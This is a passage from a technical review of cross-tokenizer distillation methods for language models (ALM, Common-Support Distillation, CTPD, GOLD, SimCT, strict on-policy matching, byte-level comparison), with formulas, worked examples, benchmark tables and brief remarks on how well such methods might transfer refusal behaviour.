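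They also tested whether the learned attention helps. It mostly found the matched spans but was noisy on repeated tokens such as numbers. Replacing it with equal weights over the spans from a boundary search gave practically the same score, 18.51, though this took more compute in their implementation. DSKD's advantage therefore seems to come from the shared heads. Tsiapali and colleagues improved the attention by training a small network to distinguish the two models' inputs to the attention, while training the student's map to make that network fail. This raised the score to 18.81, just above the 18.69 for a teacher with GPT-2's own tokenizer, although that teacher was also weaker than Qwen. *DWA-KD*, by Vu, Pham and colleagues, keeps the two shared spaces and adds entropy-based weights for each token.

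### Matching the probability of a span

Approximate Likelihood Matching (ALM), the method in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, compares the models one matched span at a time. Let P be the teacher's probability for a span given the text before it, and Q the student's. Each is a product of token probabilities:

P = teacher(t₁) · teacher(t₂) · …

Q = student(s₁) · student(s₂) · …

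Each factor is conditional on the preceding tokens. Since ALM cannot sum over the infinitely many strings that could replace the span, it keeps the observed span as one outcome and merges all the other strings into a second. Their total probabilities are 1 − P and 1 − Q, so the sum has only two terms:

two-outcome KL = P · log (P / Q) + (1 − P) · log ((1 − P) / (1 − Q))

For a span with P = 0.12 and Q = 0.08, using natural logarithms, the first term is 0.12 · log 1.5 = 0.0487 and the second is 0.88 · log (0.88 / 0.92) = −0.0391. Their sum is about 0.0095 nats.

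The gradient shows what training does with this number. The derivative of the two-outcome KL with respect to log Q is

(Q − P) / (1 − Q)

which here is −0.04 / 0.92, or about −0.043. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the student's probability for the span. Since log Q is the sum of the student's token log probabilities, each token in the span gets the same push on its log probability. ALM can thus train the student on *unhappiness* without deciding whether *un* or *happiness* is responsible for the difference.

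Merging outcomes can hide disagreement between the teacher and the student. Suppose the teacher divides its remaining 88% evenly between two other continuations, while the student gives one of them 91% and the other 1%. The two-outcome KL is still 0.0095, but the full KL is 1.39. The two-outcome KL never exceeds the full KL. The paper's main text calls the two-outcome KL an upper bound on the full KL, but its appendix proves that it is a lower bound.

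If the texts contain only refusals, the student learns how likely each refusal should be, but not how to divide the remaining probability between a partial answer and a dangerous one. To teach the student which requests to answer and which to refuse, developers would probably want texts that include both an answer and a refusal for the same request.

The probability of a long span is a product of many factors, so both it and its gradient become tiny. ALM therefore raises P and Q to the power 1/τ before comparing them, which gives unlikely spans more influence relative to likely ones. With τ = 100, the setting in the main experiments, 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.979 and 0.975. The exact value of τ seems to matter little. In short tests that moved Gemma 2 2B to another tokenizer, the average score was 56.1 with τ = 1, 56.3 with τ = 5 and 55.5 with τ = 100.

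### Correcting for the end of a span

Tokenization bias can make P and Q describe different events. Suppose a text ends in the tokens *Hello* and *Worl*, and the teacher's vocabulary contains *World*. The next letter cannot be *d*, because the tokenizer would then have produced *World* instead. A student that works in single bytes has no such restriction, so its probability for *Worl* includes texts that continue to *World*.

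ALM corrects for this by adding the end of the word to the event. It multiplies the probability of the span by the probability that the next token starts with a boundary character, such as a space or line break:

corrected P = P · Σ teacher(e), summing over every token e that starts with a boundary character.

The student's probability gets the same correction, so both values are the probability of these characters followed by the end of a word. The correction takes little extra computation because each model already computes the distribution after the span.

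If the teacher in the earlier example gives the end of the word a 90% chance and the student gives it 60%, the correction changes the probabilities to 0.108 and 0.048 and triples the two-outcome KL to about 0.030. When the word is very unlikely to end there, the multiplication would reduce the span's probability to almost nothing, so ALM drops spans where the teacher's probability of an ending is below a threshold, which is 10% in the main experiments. In the short tests with Gemma 2, the correction raised the average from 54.1 to 55.5, and adding the threshold raised it to 55.6. The correction doesn't account for differences in the tokens before the span.

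Without the correction, ALM needs only the teacher's probability for each token in the text. An interface that returns log probabilities for the tokens its model generates could therefore provide these for the teacher's own answers. The correction also requires the combined probability of all tokens that could follow the end of a word, which a list of the 20 most likely tokens can only approximate.

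### A mathematics teacher with a smaller student

To test ALM with a large teacher and a small student, the paper distils OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a model specialized in mathematics, into Gemma 2 2B. The student trained for 5,000 steps on worked solutions from the teacher's training dataset. Runs that combined several losses weighted them so that their gradients in the last layer were equal in size. Besides GSM8K, the evaluation used MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

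| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text alone | 67.2 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| DSKD | 65.7 | 34.9 | 50.3 |
| MinED | 64.9 | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| ALM alone | 68.5 | 36.7 | 52.6 |
| ALM and fine-tuning on text | 70.2 | 36.4 | 53.3 |
| Teacher | 88.9 | 60.2 | 74.6 |

Most of what the student learned came from the texts. The general-purpose, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B scored 8.7, and fine-tuning on the solutions alone brought the student to 51.7. Adding ALM raised the score by another 1.6 points, about 7% of the remaining gap to the teacher. That gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if the two scores are treated as independent. DSKD and MinED, which both include the same fine-tuning, scored lower than fine-tuning alone. DSKD's good results with GPT-2 did not carry over to this larger student and harder task.

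ALM can also work without fine-tuning on the text, whereas ULD, MinED and DSKD all rely on that fine-tuning because their own losses can be low even when the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. This could be useful for alignment, where some informative texts are examples of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on a harmful answer teaches the student to write it, while ALM teaches the student to give it the same low probability as the teacher does.

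### Keeping the alternatives

Merging everything outside the observed span is often unnecessary. Where both tokenizers have a single token, the two models have already computed probabilities for thousands of shared alternatives. Common-Support Distillation, the method in *CSD*, compares a list of shared outcomes plus one residual outcome for everything else. The list depends on the shape of the matched span:

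- **One token on each side:** the list contains every pair of tokens with identical text.
- **One token against several:** all but the last of the several tokens stay fixed, and the last one varies. If the student has *120* as one token and the teacher splits it into three digits, the list runs from *120* to *129*.
- **Several tokens on both sides:** the list contains only the observed span, as in ALM.

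Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 50% to *1*, then 40% to *2*, and then 70% to *0* and 20% to *5*. Multiplying these gives 14% for *120* and 4% for *125*, which can be compared directly with the student's probabilities for those two tokens. This provides a signal for the multi-digit numbers that GOLD handled badly, and it doesn't require X-Token's check of which categories match.

The residual outcome also keeps training from always lowering the probability of unshared tokens. Training now raises their total probability if the student assigns them less than the teacher does and lowers it if the student assigns them more, but it still doesn't distinguish among them.

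The default version compares the two lists using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from their midpoint. It gives five times the weight to spans that either tokenizer splits into several tokens, and it adds ordinary next-token training. The next table shows average scores on five tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming after 30,000 training steps.

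| Method | Llama 3.2 1B from Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B from Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 1B from Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 1B from Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts, no teacher | 30.79 | 30.79 | 25.17 | 25.17 |
| ULD | 29.18 | 32.46 | 21.49 | 23.73 |
| ALM | 31.92 | 32.54 | 26.38 | 27.17 |
| X-Token | 32.46 | 35.18 | 27.04 | 23.60 |
| Common-Support Distillation | 33.84 | 35.84 | 27.71 | 28.98 |

ULD did worse than having no teacher in three of the four settings, even though this version merged tokens into matched spans first. Common-Support Distillation had the highest average in all four. It also beat ordinary distillation from larger models in the students' own families, which gave 30.99 for Llama and 26.54 for Gemma. Those teachers were much weaker than Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini, so a better teacher more than made up for the mismatch in tokenizers. Both students learned more from Phi-4-mini than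 from Qwen3, although Qwen3 had the higher benchmark average (64.94 versus 60.25).

Most of the lead over ALM probably comes from spans where both models have one token, which make up 90% to 98% of the total. Using only the observed span everywhere else lowered Llama's average from 33.84 to 33.58 with Qwen3 and from 35.84 to 35.22 with Phi-4-mini, still well above ALM. The two methods also used different divergences and weights, and ALM ran without its optional activation matching, so these differences may explain some of the lead.

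The student can learn from only part of the teacher's distribution. With only Qwen3's 16 most likely tokens at each position, Llama still averaged 33.25, and each training step took about half as long. OpenAI's interface can return 20 alternatives for some models, so a commercial teacher could in principle provide a similar signal, at least on answers it had written itself.

In a test more relevant to alignment, an instruction-tuned student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained for 2,000 steps with Qwen3 14B as its teacher. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit, the student initially satisfied every instruction in 74.5% of prompts. Training on the texts without a teacher lowered this to 71.7%, and ALM lowered it to 70.1%, but Common-Support Distillation raised it to 76.7%. So a method can improve a student's average score, as ALM did here, and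 still damage behaviour that earlier tuning had established. IFEval doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the result for Common-Support Distillation may not extend to that behaviour.

### Passing on preferences

The losses above transfer the teacher's predictions in general, including its skills and its writing habits. Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, concentrate on preferences between answers. Their Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the log-ratio formula. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, DPO minimizes

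loss = −log σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)])

where r(y) = log (student(y) / reference(y)).

The reference is normally a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. CTPD uses the teacher instead and splits each answer into matched spans by character position, giving each span its own weight:

r(y) = Σ wᵢ · log (student(spanᵢ) / reference(spanᵢ))

The spans are needed because the weights differ. If all the weights were 1, the sum would equal the log-ratio for the whole answer, which can be computed from the two models without matching their tokens.

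The weights focus training on the parts of an answer that distinguish good behaviour from bad. They come from two further copies of the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues tune one with DPO on the preference pairs and the other on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. In a preferred answer, a span that is three times as likely under the first copy as under the second gets a weight of 3. Clipping keeps these weights between about 0.6 and 4.5. In a rejected answer the ratio is inverted, so spans that are more likely under the second copy get larger weights.

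Using the teacher as the reference changes how much each pair counts. Define a model's lead as its log probability for A minus its log probability for B. In ordinary DPO, the size of the update is proportional to

σ(β · [reference's lead − student's lead])

If β is 0.1, as in CTPD, and the student favors neither response, a reference lead of 10 nats gives a weight of 0.73 and a lead of −10 nats gives 0.27. At these leads, pairs where the teacher agrees with the label count almost three times as much as pairs where it disagrees, which may reduce the effect of mistaken labels.

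The teacher used as the reference has had ordinary fine-tuning but no preference tuning. Its tuned copies influence the student only through the weights, and the preferences come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 labelled pairs. CTPD therefore depends on good labels and uses the teacher to get more out of them.

Nguyen and colleagues distilled Qwen 2.5 14B into Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged scores across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods.

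| Method | 8B student: average / TruthfulQA | 1B student: average / TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.99 / 45.19 | 40.67 / 37.66 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 64.54 / 51.72 | 41.35 / 41.17 |
| DSKD | 63.16 / 51.77 | 41.12 / 40.72 |
| ULD | 63.35 / 50.31 | 41.00 / 41.20 |
| DPO | 65.64 / 52.16 | 41.68 / 41.79 |
| DPO with token weights | 66.16 / 53.86 | 42.60 / 43.49 |
| CTPD | 67.42 / 55.22 | 43.26 / 46.34 |
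| Teacher | 75.74 / 58.51 | 71.95 / 56.37 |

CTPD beat the strongest alternative, DPO with token weights, by 1.26 points for the larger student and 0.66 for the smaller one. ULD and DSKD again had lower average scores than fine-tuning on text.

The teacher served as the reference and supplied the weights, and both roles contributed to the result. Using the student as the reference instead lowered the 8B average from 67.42 to 65.27, slightly below ordinary DPO. Taking the weights from tuned copies of the student lowered it to 65.88. Random weights lowered it to 54.80, which shows that bad weights do harm. That score doesn't measure how much good weights help, because the random weights ranged from −1 to 1, so about half of the spans pushed training in the wrong direction.

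None of the six benchmarks tests refusals or harmlessness. The closest is TruthfulQA, where the 1B student gained 2.85 points over DPO with token weights. Both teachers were also larger than their students. When the teacher is the reference, an optimally tuned model has the teacher's distribution, shifted towards preferred answers. This is an improvement for a small student, but a small trusted teacher could pull a larger student towards its own weaker answers.

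## Distilling on the student's own answers

A student trained on fixed texts learns to predict each token from a passage that someone else wrote. In use, it predicts each token from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. If it averages one serious mistake per 1,000 tokens, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one, and its training has not covered how to continue after a mistake.

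In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Suppose a student tends to start complying with a dangerous request. Training on the teacher's refusals can make that start less likely, but it can't teach the student to stop halfway, because none of the refusals begin that way. If the student writes such an answer during training, the teacher's probabilities at each token show how the teacher would have continued, and it may well have broken off.

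Hugging Face compared mixtures of the two kinds of text, using a teacher and student with almost identical tokenizers. Scores tended to rise with the share of student-written answers, and training only on those answers gave the best result.

### The training loop

With different tokenizers, one round of training works as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the student, using the student's chat template.
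2. Decode the answer into plain text.
3. Rebuild the conversation in the teacher's template, append the answer, and split it with the teacher's tokenizer.
4. Run the teacher once over this text to get its probabilities at every position.
5. Match the two tokenizations at their shared boundaries.
6. Update the student, then sample new answers from the updated version.

The teacher doesn't generate any text, so step 4 takes fairly little compute. But it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so in practice the teacher needs open weights or an owner willing to provide them.

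The simplest update looks only at the tokens the student actually wrote. Each one gets an advantage:

advantage = log teacher(token) − log student(token)

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If the teacher gives a token 20% and the student gives it 5%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. Averaged over the student's samples, the advantage is the negative reverse KL divergence, so training reduces the reverse KL one sample at a time.

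A fuller update compares the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position. If the student writes *Sure*, the simple update can only make *Sure* less likely, while the fuller one can also make *Sorry* more likely in the same step.

### Skipping unmatched tokens

SimpleOPD, the method of He and colleagues, uses the simple update. For tokens without a one-to-one match, it uses the student's own log probability in place of the teacher's, so the advantage is zero and those tokens get no teacher signal.

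Their teacher, SU-01, has 30 billion parameters and specializes in mathematical proofs. Intern-S2-Preview, a student with a different tokenizer, rose from 21.7 to 44.5 on ProofBench, a set of proof problems with answers graded by another model, while the teacher scored 45.0. A slightly larger student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, rose from 73.2 to 80.2 on AnswerBench, which checks final answers, passing the teacher's 77.5. He and colleagues used AnswerBench to help choose the best version of each student, which may have inflated that score a little. The result is still encouraging for teaching larger models with smaller ones. Hugging Face, by contrast, had concluded from its own experiments that the teacher's ability effectively caps the student's.

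The teacher's very long reasoning caused problems that ignoring the end markers only partly solved. He and colleagues also penalized the student's KL divergence from its starting version, which brought the share of cut-off answers close to zero. On ProofBench, Intern-S2-Preview reached 38.1 with the end markers ignored, 38.5 with the penalty and 44.5 with both. The drawback for alignment is that the penalty discourages changes to the student's existing behaviour, including behaviour the teacher is supposed to correct.

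Transfer to Gemma 4 was weaker. Its ProofBench score rose from 25.5 to 34.2, but its AnswerBench score fell from 68.8 to 67.5. He et al. point to Gemma's very different tokenizer, but Gemma also differs from the other students in architecture and earlier training.

### Dividing a span's score among its tokens

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, also use the simple update but give every token a signal. They add up the teacher's log probabilities over a matched span and divide the total among the student's tokens in proportion to the student's own log probabilities. If T and S are the teacher's and student's total log probabilities for the span, then

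advantage of token i = (T / S − 1) · log student(i)

In the earlier example, the student wrote *unhappiness* as *un* (2%) and *happiness* (30%), and the teacher gave the whole word a probability of 0.86%. The span's total advantage is 0.35, of which *un* gets 0.27 and *happiness* gets 0.08. The rule is based on the assumption that the token with the lower student probability deserves more of the credit. The teacher's output doesn't confirm this assumption, but the span's total is correct.

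When the student has a single token and the teacher has several, there is nothing to divide. In one example, the teacher, Qwen, splits *120* into three digits with log probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, which add up to about −7.12. The student, Llama, gives its single token −9.21. Subtracting this from the teacher's total gives an advantage of 2.09.

Niu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 400,000 worked solutions and then distilled Qwen3 8B into it. Distillation raised the average score on six tests of mathematics, science and programming from 35.1 to 40.7. Distilling with ALM on fixed texts gave an average of 35.7. They also tested their method on two Qwen3 models with the same tokenizer, and the average gain was 5.5 points, compared with 5.6 across tokenizers. They conclude that a tokenizer mismatch does not weaken distillation.

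The averages are similar, but the gains vary widely between tests. On AIME 2025, a competition exam, the gain was 11.6 points across tokenizers and 0.9 with the same tokenizer. Llama started at 1.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score far higher, so its 6.1-point gain there probably came largely from giving answers in a form the grader could read.

With 20,000 prompts, the method raised Llama's score on AIME 2024 from 38.5% to 44.4%. Niu and colleagues estimate that to match this, further fine-tuning on fixed solutions would have needed 482,000 more examples and 24 times the computation. They extrapolated from only two measurements on an exam with 30 problems. *CAST* (2026) builds on their matching procedure and regroups the matched tokens into chunks of six before assigning credit.

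### Adding spans to the list of candidates

GOLD and SimCT use the fuller update, so they need a list of outcomes that both models can score. For a span of several tokens, GOLD takes the distribution at the first token and multiplies all of it by the probabilities of the span's later tokens. At *un*, GOLD multiplies the student's whole distribution by 0.3, the student's probability for *happiness*. This gives the right value for *unhappiness*, but it also shrinks the probability of every alternative to *un* by an unrelated factor.

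Hugging Face tested GOLD on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher, Qwen3 4B, solved 71% of the problems. Llama 3.2 1B improved from 2% to 42%, about 20% better than with reinforcement learning, but Gemma 3 1B only improved from 2% to 3%. Hugging Face attributes the difference to vocabulary overlap (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two vocabularies), which was 64% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma.

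The Gemma figure looks too low. NVIDIA found 63% of Qwen3's tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, which would make the overlap around 30% by Hugging Face's measure. The likely cause is that the two tokenizers use different symbols for a leading space. If so, GOLD failed to match thousands of tokens that the models share. The Llama result may also understate how well the method works, because Hugging Face did not fix the start-marker fault in its boundary search until June 2026, when it switched to byte positions.

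*SimCT* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the shared vocabulary with the unmatched spans in an answer, treating each span as one more candidate. A span's score is its average log probability per token. SimCT rescales all the scores so they add up to one, then applies reverse KL.

Averaging per token can make the models appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose both models give *happy* a probability of 1%, but the teacher writes it in two tokens and the student in three. The averaged scores correspond to per-token probabilities of 10% for the teacher and 21.5% for the student, so training would lower the student's probability for a word on which the models already agree. Averaging per token still did best in practice, with an average score of 32.8 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 32.2 for averaging per byte and 32.0 for no averaging.

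The next table shows average scores on two mathematics and two programming tests. All students were first fine-tuned on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. The last column gives the teacher's average probability on shared tokens.

| Teacher and student | Start | Shared tokens only | SimCT | Teacher's probability on shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 30.94 | 31.12 | 32.80 | 94.8% |
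| Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4-mini | 51.30 | 52.02 | 55.06 | 99.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, Gemma 2 2B | 31.11 | 31.49 | 32.58 | 94.0% |

Using shared tokens alone barely improved on the starting point, and adding the spans gained another 1.1 to 3.0 points. Sun and colleagues also trained on selected spans to find out where the benefit came from. Training on the half of the spans where shared tokens had the least of the teacher's probability gave 88% of the full gain, while training on the other half gave 56%. Numbers, code and operators helped more than word pieces and formatting.

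### Mapping probabilities through shared beginnings

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's whole distribution into the student's vocabulary. The method assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that is a prefix of it. If the teacher gives *bells* 17% and *bellow* 9%, and the student has *bell* but neither longer word, then *bell* gets their combined 26%. Probability that can't be assigned to any student token goes into a residual category. When the student is partway through a teacher token, the method keeps only the teacher tokens that fit the bytes already written.

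The conversion is exact at more than 99% of positions if the student's tokenizer always picks the longest token that fits. This assumption is an approximation, because byte-pair tokenizers apply their merges in a fixed order. Most of the remaining cases are student tokens that cover several teacher tokens, and the method corrects for these by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for those tokens in sequence. In these experiments, the student closes its reasoning with a single token that one teacher splits into three. Without the correction, the target would give the closing token almost no probability, and the student would learn never to stop reasoning.

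Wang and colleagues distilled three teachers separately into Qwen3.5 2B, which averaged 24.7 on six mathematics and programming tests before training.

| Teacher | Best rival method | Byte-Prefix, default loss | Byte-Prefix, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3 (SimCT) | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 34.9 (fine-tuning on teacher's answers) | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 32.8 (ULD) | 33.8 | 38.7 |

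Their headline gains of 3.7 to 6.6 points come from the forward KL column. They picked forward KL as the best of three losses on the same tests, so the default column, with leads of 0.5 to 3.7 points, is probably a fairer comparison with competing methods.

An accurate conversion could also do harm. In one run with GLM-Z1, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while mathematics scores held steady. The programs failed because training gradually ruined their indentation. Where the student had written only spaces or tabs, the target reflected how the teacher's tokenizer groups whitespace. Skipping those positions, about 3.5% of all positions in code, prevented the collapse.

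*Beyond Token Alignment* addresses the case where the student needs two tokens to write what the teacher writes in one. Its method trains the total probability of all student tokens that could complete the text, without constraining how that total is split among them. The method improved mathematics, code and science scores, in one case with a trillion-parameter teacher and a 35-billion-parameter student.

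### How much strict matching covers

This effort would be unnecessary if the unmatched tokens hardly mattered. Hou and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, using three teacher-student pairs and 20,000 prompts, half mathematics and half code. Their strict method applies reverse KL over the shared vocabulary only at positions where one student token matches one teacher token. They counted the matched tokens in the 51,200 student answers that each run produced, and measured the probabilities separately on answers from the untrained students.

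| Teacher and student | Vocabulary overlap | Student tokens matched | Teacher tokens matched | Teacher's probability on shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3% | 93.6% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Phi-4-mini | 39.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.9% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 99.9% |

The overlap is again the number of shared tokens divided by the number of all distinct tokens. It poorly predicted how much text would match, since the pair with the lowest overlap had the highest coverage. Most of the unshared tokens rarely appear in these answers.

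A model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so distillation doesn't need the whole shared vocabulary. The student's 16 most probable shared tokens carried at least 93.5% of the teacher's probability on average. Hou and colleagues therefore also tried training on only those 16 tokens, and on only the top 128.

The next table gives accuracy in mathematics, in code and overall, with the two subjects weighted equally. Grouped ULD merges tokens into matched spans before comparing probabilities by rank.

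| Method | Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 | Granite to Phi-4-mini | Granite to Qwen2.5 Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3 / 35.6 / 27.0 | 33.1 / 40.0 / 36.6 | 24.6 / 34.5 / 29.6 |
| ULD | 20.5 / 37.7 / 29.1 | 35.2 / 42.0 / 38.6 | 33.4 / 20.9 / 27.1 |
| Grouped ULD | 23.0 / 39.3 / 31.1 | 35.3 / 41.4 / 38.4 | 33.1 / 32.0 / 32.6 |
| GOLD | 21.2 / 33.1 / 27.2 | 36.2 / 47.3 / 41.8 | 38.3 / 54.8 / 46.6 |
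| SimCT | 25.3 / 37.9 / 31.6 | 36.7 / 46.7 / 41.7 | 38.6 / 53.6 / 46.1 |
| Strict, all shared tokens | 26.6 / 39.1 / 32.9 | 37.5 / 47.5 / 42.5 | 39.9 / 54.8 / 47.4 |
| Strict, top 16 | 26.9 / 38.4 / 32.6 | 37.2 / 47.3 / 42.3 | 39.1 / 55.1 / 47.1 |
| Strict, top 128 | 26.3 / 38.4 / 32.4 | 37.3 / 47.8 / 42.5 | 39.7 / 55.6 / 47.7 |
| Teacher | 39.6 / 58.4 / 49.0 | 47.3 / 63.3 / 55.3 | 47.3 / 63.3 / 55.3 |

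All three strict versions scored higher overall than every rival. The top 16 tokens preserved at least 96% of the gain from the full shared vocabulary. The strict method also trained on the end of each answer, which the ULD and GOLD runs left out, and this may have helped it.

The lead grew with a much stronger teacher. When Qwen3 235B taught Granite 4.1 8B, the strict top-16 method raised the overall score from 51.3 to 62.5, recovering 49% of the gap to the teacher. SimCT reached 56.3 and GOLD 54.0. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Llama 3.2 3B's success rate rose from 10.7% to 30.3% with the strict method and to 28.5% with SimCT. Its teacher, Qwen3 4B, scored 29.6%.

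### Adding the unmatched spans back

Hou and colleagues then added a second loss for the unmatched spans. For each one, it squares the difference between the student's and teacher's total log probabilities:

total loss = strict loss + λ · Σ (log student(span) − log teacher(span))²

They tried six values of λ from 0.25 to 1.5 on each of the three pairs. All 18 settings lowered overall accuracy, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. The 18 comparisons are not independent, because the six runs for each pair share one strict run as their baseline, and a lucky baseline would make all six look bad. The pattern across three pairs is still fairly convincing.

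The span loss may do harm partly because it is a cruder signal. At a matched position, the strict loss compares many alternatives, while the span loss has only a single number for the span the student wrote. The span loss also applies the full difference to every token in the span. For *unhappiness*, with λ = 1, *un* and *happiness* each get a push of 0.71, while Niu and colleagues' rule gives them 0.27 and 0.08.

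Hou and colleagues measured the gradients of the span and strict losses at four points in the strict runs. A gradient is the direction in which a loss would move the student's parameters. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For two of the pairs, the cosine between the span and strict gradients stayed between −0.02 and 0.07. For Granite and Qwen2.5, it started at −0.36 and rose to about zero. For reference, they split the strict positions in half at random and compared the halves' gradients, which gave cosines above 0.95 at the start.

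The span gradient's size relative to the strict gradient also rose, from 0.29 to 1.94 for Qwen2.5 and Llama, from 0.008 to 0.23 for Granite and Phi-4-mini, and from 0.015 to 0.27 for Granite and Qwen2.5. Hou and colleagues suggest that large, unrelated updates may have disrupted what the student was learning from the strict loss.

This explanation is plausible but far from established. By the end of training, even the gradients from two random halves of the strict positions were barely aligned, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.25. The strict gradient should also shrink as the strict loss falls, so the ratio could grow even if the span signal were useful. The one pair with clearly opposed gradients did not lose the most accuracy, perhaps because its span gradient was so small at that stage.

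### Whether the discarded signal is useful

Unmatched spans improved the students in Sun and colleagues' experiments but made them worse in Hou and colleagues'. Their different objectives partly explain the disagreement. SimCT scores a span against the alternatives within a single distribution and averages over the span's length. The squared loss treats each span in isolation and can become very large when the teacher assigns the span a low probability. The 18 failures are therefore evidence against the squared loss, but another loss might make good use of the same spans.

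The objectives can't fully explain the difference in results, because Hou and colleagues also ran SimCT, and it scored 0.8 to 1.3 points below the strict method. They used the same training software as Sun and colleagues, which makes an error in their copy of SimCT less likely. SimCT had its largest lead over shared tokens with Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini, where shared tokens already carried 99.3% of the teacher's probability, so worse overlap in the pairs Sun and colleagues chose can't fully explain the difference either.

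The remaining possible explanation is the training set-up. Sun and colleagues' students had already been fine-tuned on the teacher's answers and then gained at most 0.7 points from shared tokens. Hou and colleagues' students, which had not been fine-tuned this way, gained 5.9 to 17.8 points from the strict method. Perhaps the unmatched spans matter more once a student has learned most of what it can from the shared tokens. The two groups also used different sampling temperatures and answer lengths. Sun and colleagues averaged five training runs per result, so their 3-point lead with Phi-4-mini is unlikely to be due to chance.

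Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that unmatched text is worth using if the conversion is good enough, but they did not compare their method with strict matching. SimCT was the best of the competing methods with one teacher but barely improved the student with the other two. Because results depend so much on the set-up, strict matching on the top 16 tokens is a sensible first attempt, since it is simple and has done well against more elaborate methods.

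### Teaching behaviour this way

The experiments described here test mathematics, programming, science questions and household tasks, and none measures refusals, honesty or preferences. The closest evidence on these is still the TruthfulQA gain from preference distillation on fixed texts. Sun and colleagues warn that better distillation can also transfer a teacher's biases, unsafe responses and false statements, and recommend safety testing before deploying the student.

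Strict matching may suit refusals fairly well, because words such as *Sorry* and *Sure* are common enough to be single tokens in most vocabularies. Rare misbehaviour is harder to correct. If a student complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, a run of 51,200 answers to such requests would contain only about 51 examples of compliance. The simple update uses only the tokens the student wrote, so the student would have little else to learn from.

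The choice of loss also matters here. Suppose the student starts with *Sorry* 0.1% of the time and *Sure* otherwise, while the teacher splits evenly between them. Both losses push the logit of *Sorry* up, but the gradient is about 0.007 in size for reverse KL and about 0.5 for forward KL, roughly 70 times as large. The top-16 method ignores *Sorry* if it is not among the student's 16 most likely tokens. A student that already refuses sometimes could learn to do so reliably from its own answers, but one that almost never refuses would probably need to train on some of the teacher's refusals first.

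## Comparing models byte by byte

Comparing models byte by byte is more general than using matched spans or shared tokens, which work only where the two tokenizations line up. Almost any tokenizer's output for a given text decodes to the same bytes. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes converting both models to distributions over byte strings as one way to combine models with different tokenizers. Each comparison then covers the 256 possible next bytes plus any special tokens, so there is no need to match vocabularies.

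Comparing bytes also keeps separate the alternatives that ALM merges into one outcome. Suppose a teacher starts its reply with *Sorry* 99% of the time and *Sure* 1% of the time, while the student does the reverse. Both words start with *S*, so the models' predictions for the first byte are the same. Their predictions differ at the second byte, *o* or *u*, where the forward KL divergence is 4.50, the same as for the whole words.

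Next-byte probabilities are hard to get from a model trained on tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte works only when the text so far ends at a natural token boundary.

### When a text stops inside a token

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. After *Hello*, the model gives the single token *world*, with its leading space, a probability of 0.03. If the prompt is *Hello wor*, the tokenizer splits it into *Hello* and *wor*, with the space attached to the second token, and the model gives *ld* a probability of only about 0.0005. The model is therefore about 60 times less likely to complete *world* after *Hello wor* than to produce the whole word after *Hello*, even though the extra letters should make *world* more likely.

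The cause is tokenization bias. The tokenizer always writes *world* as one token, so the model has learned that a token boundary after *wor* means the word isn't *world*. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the bias as any difference between the next byte's probability given the preceding bytes and its probability given the preceding tokens.

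When the break comes at the end of a user's prompt, researchers call this the prompt boundary problem. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the start of the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to continuing with *one*. Adding a space to the end of the prompt cut this probability to 0.0000005, because GPT-2 normally attaches the space to the next word.

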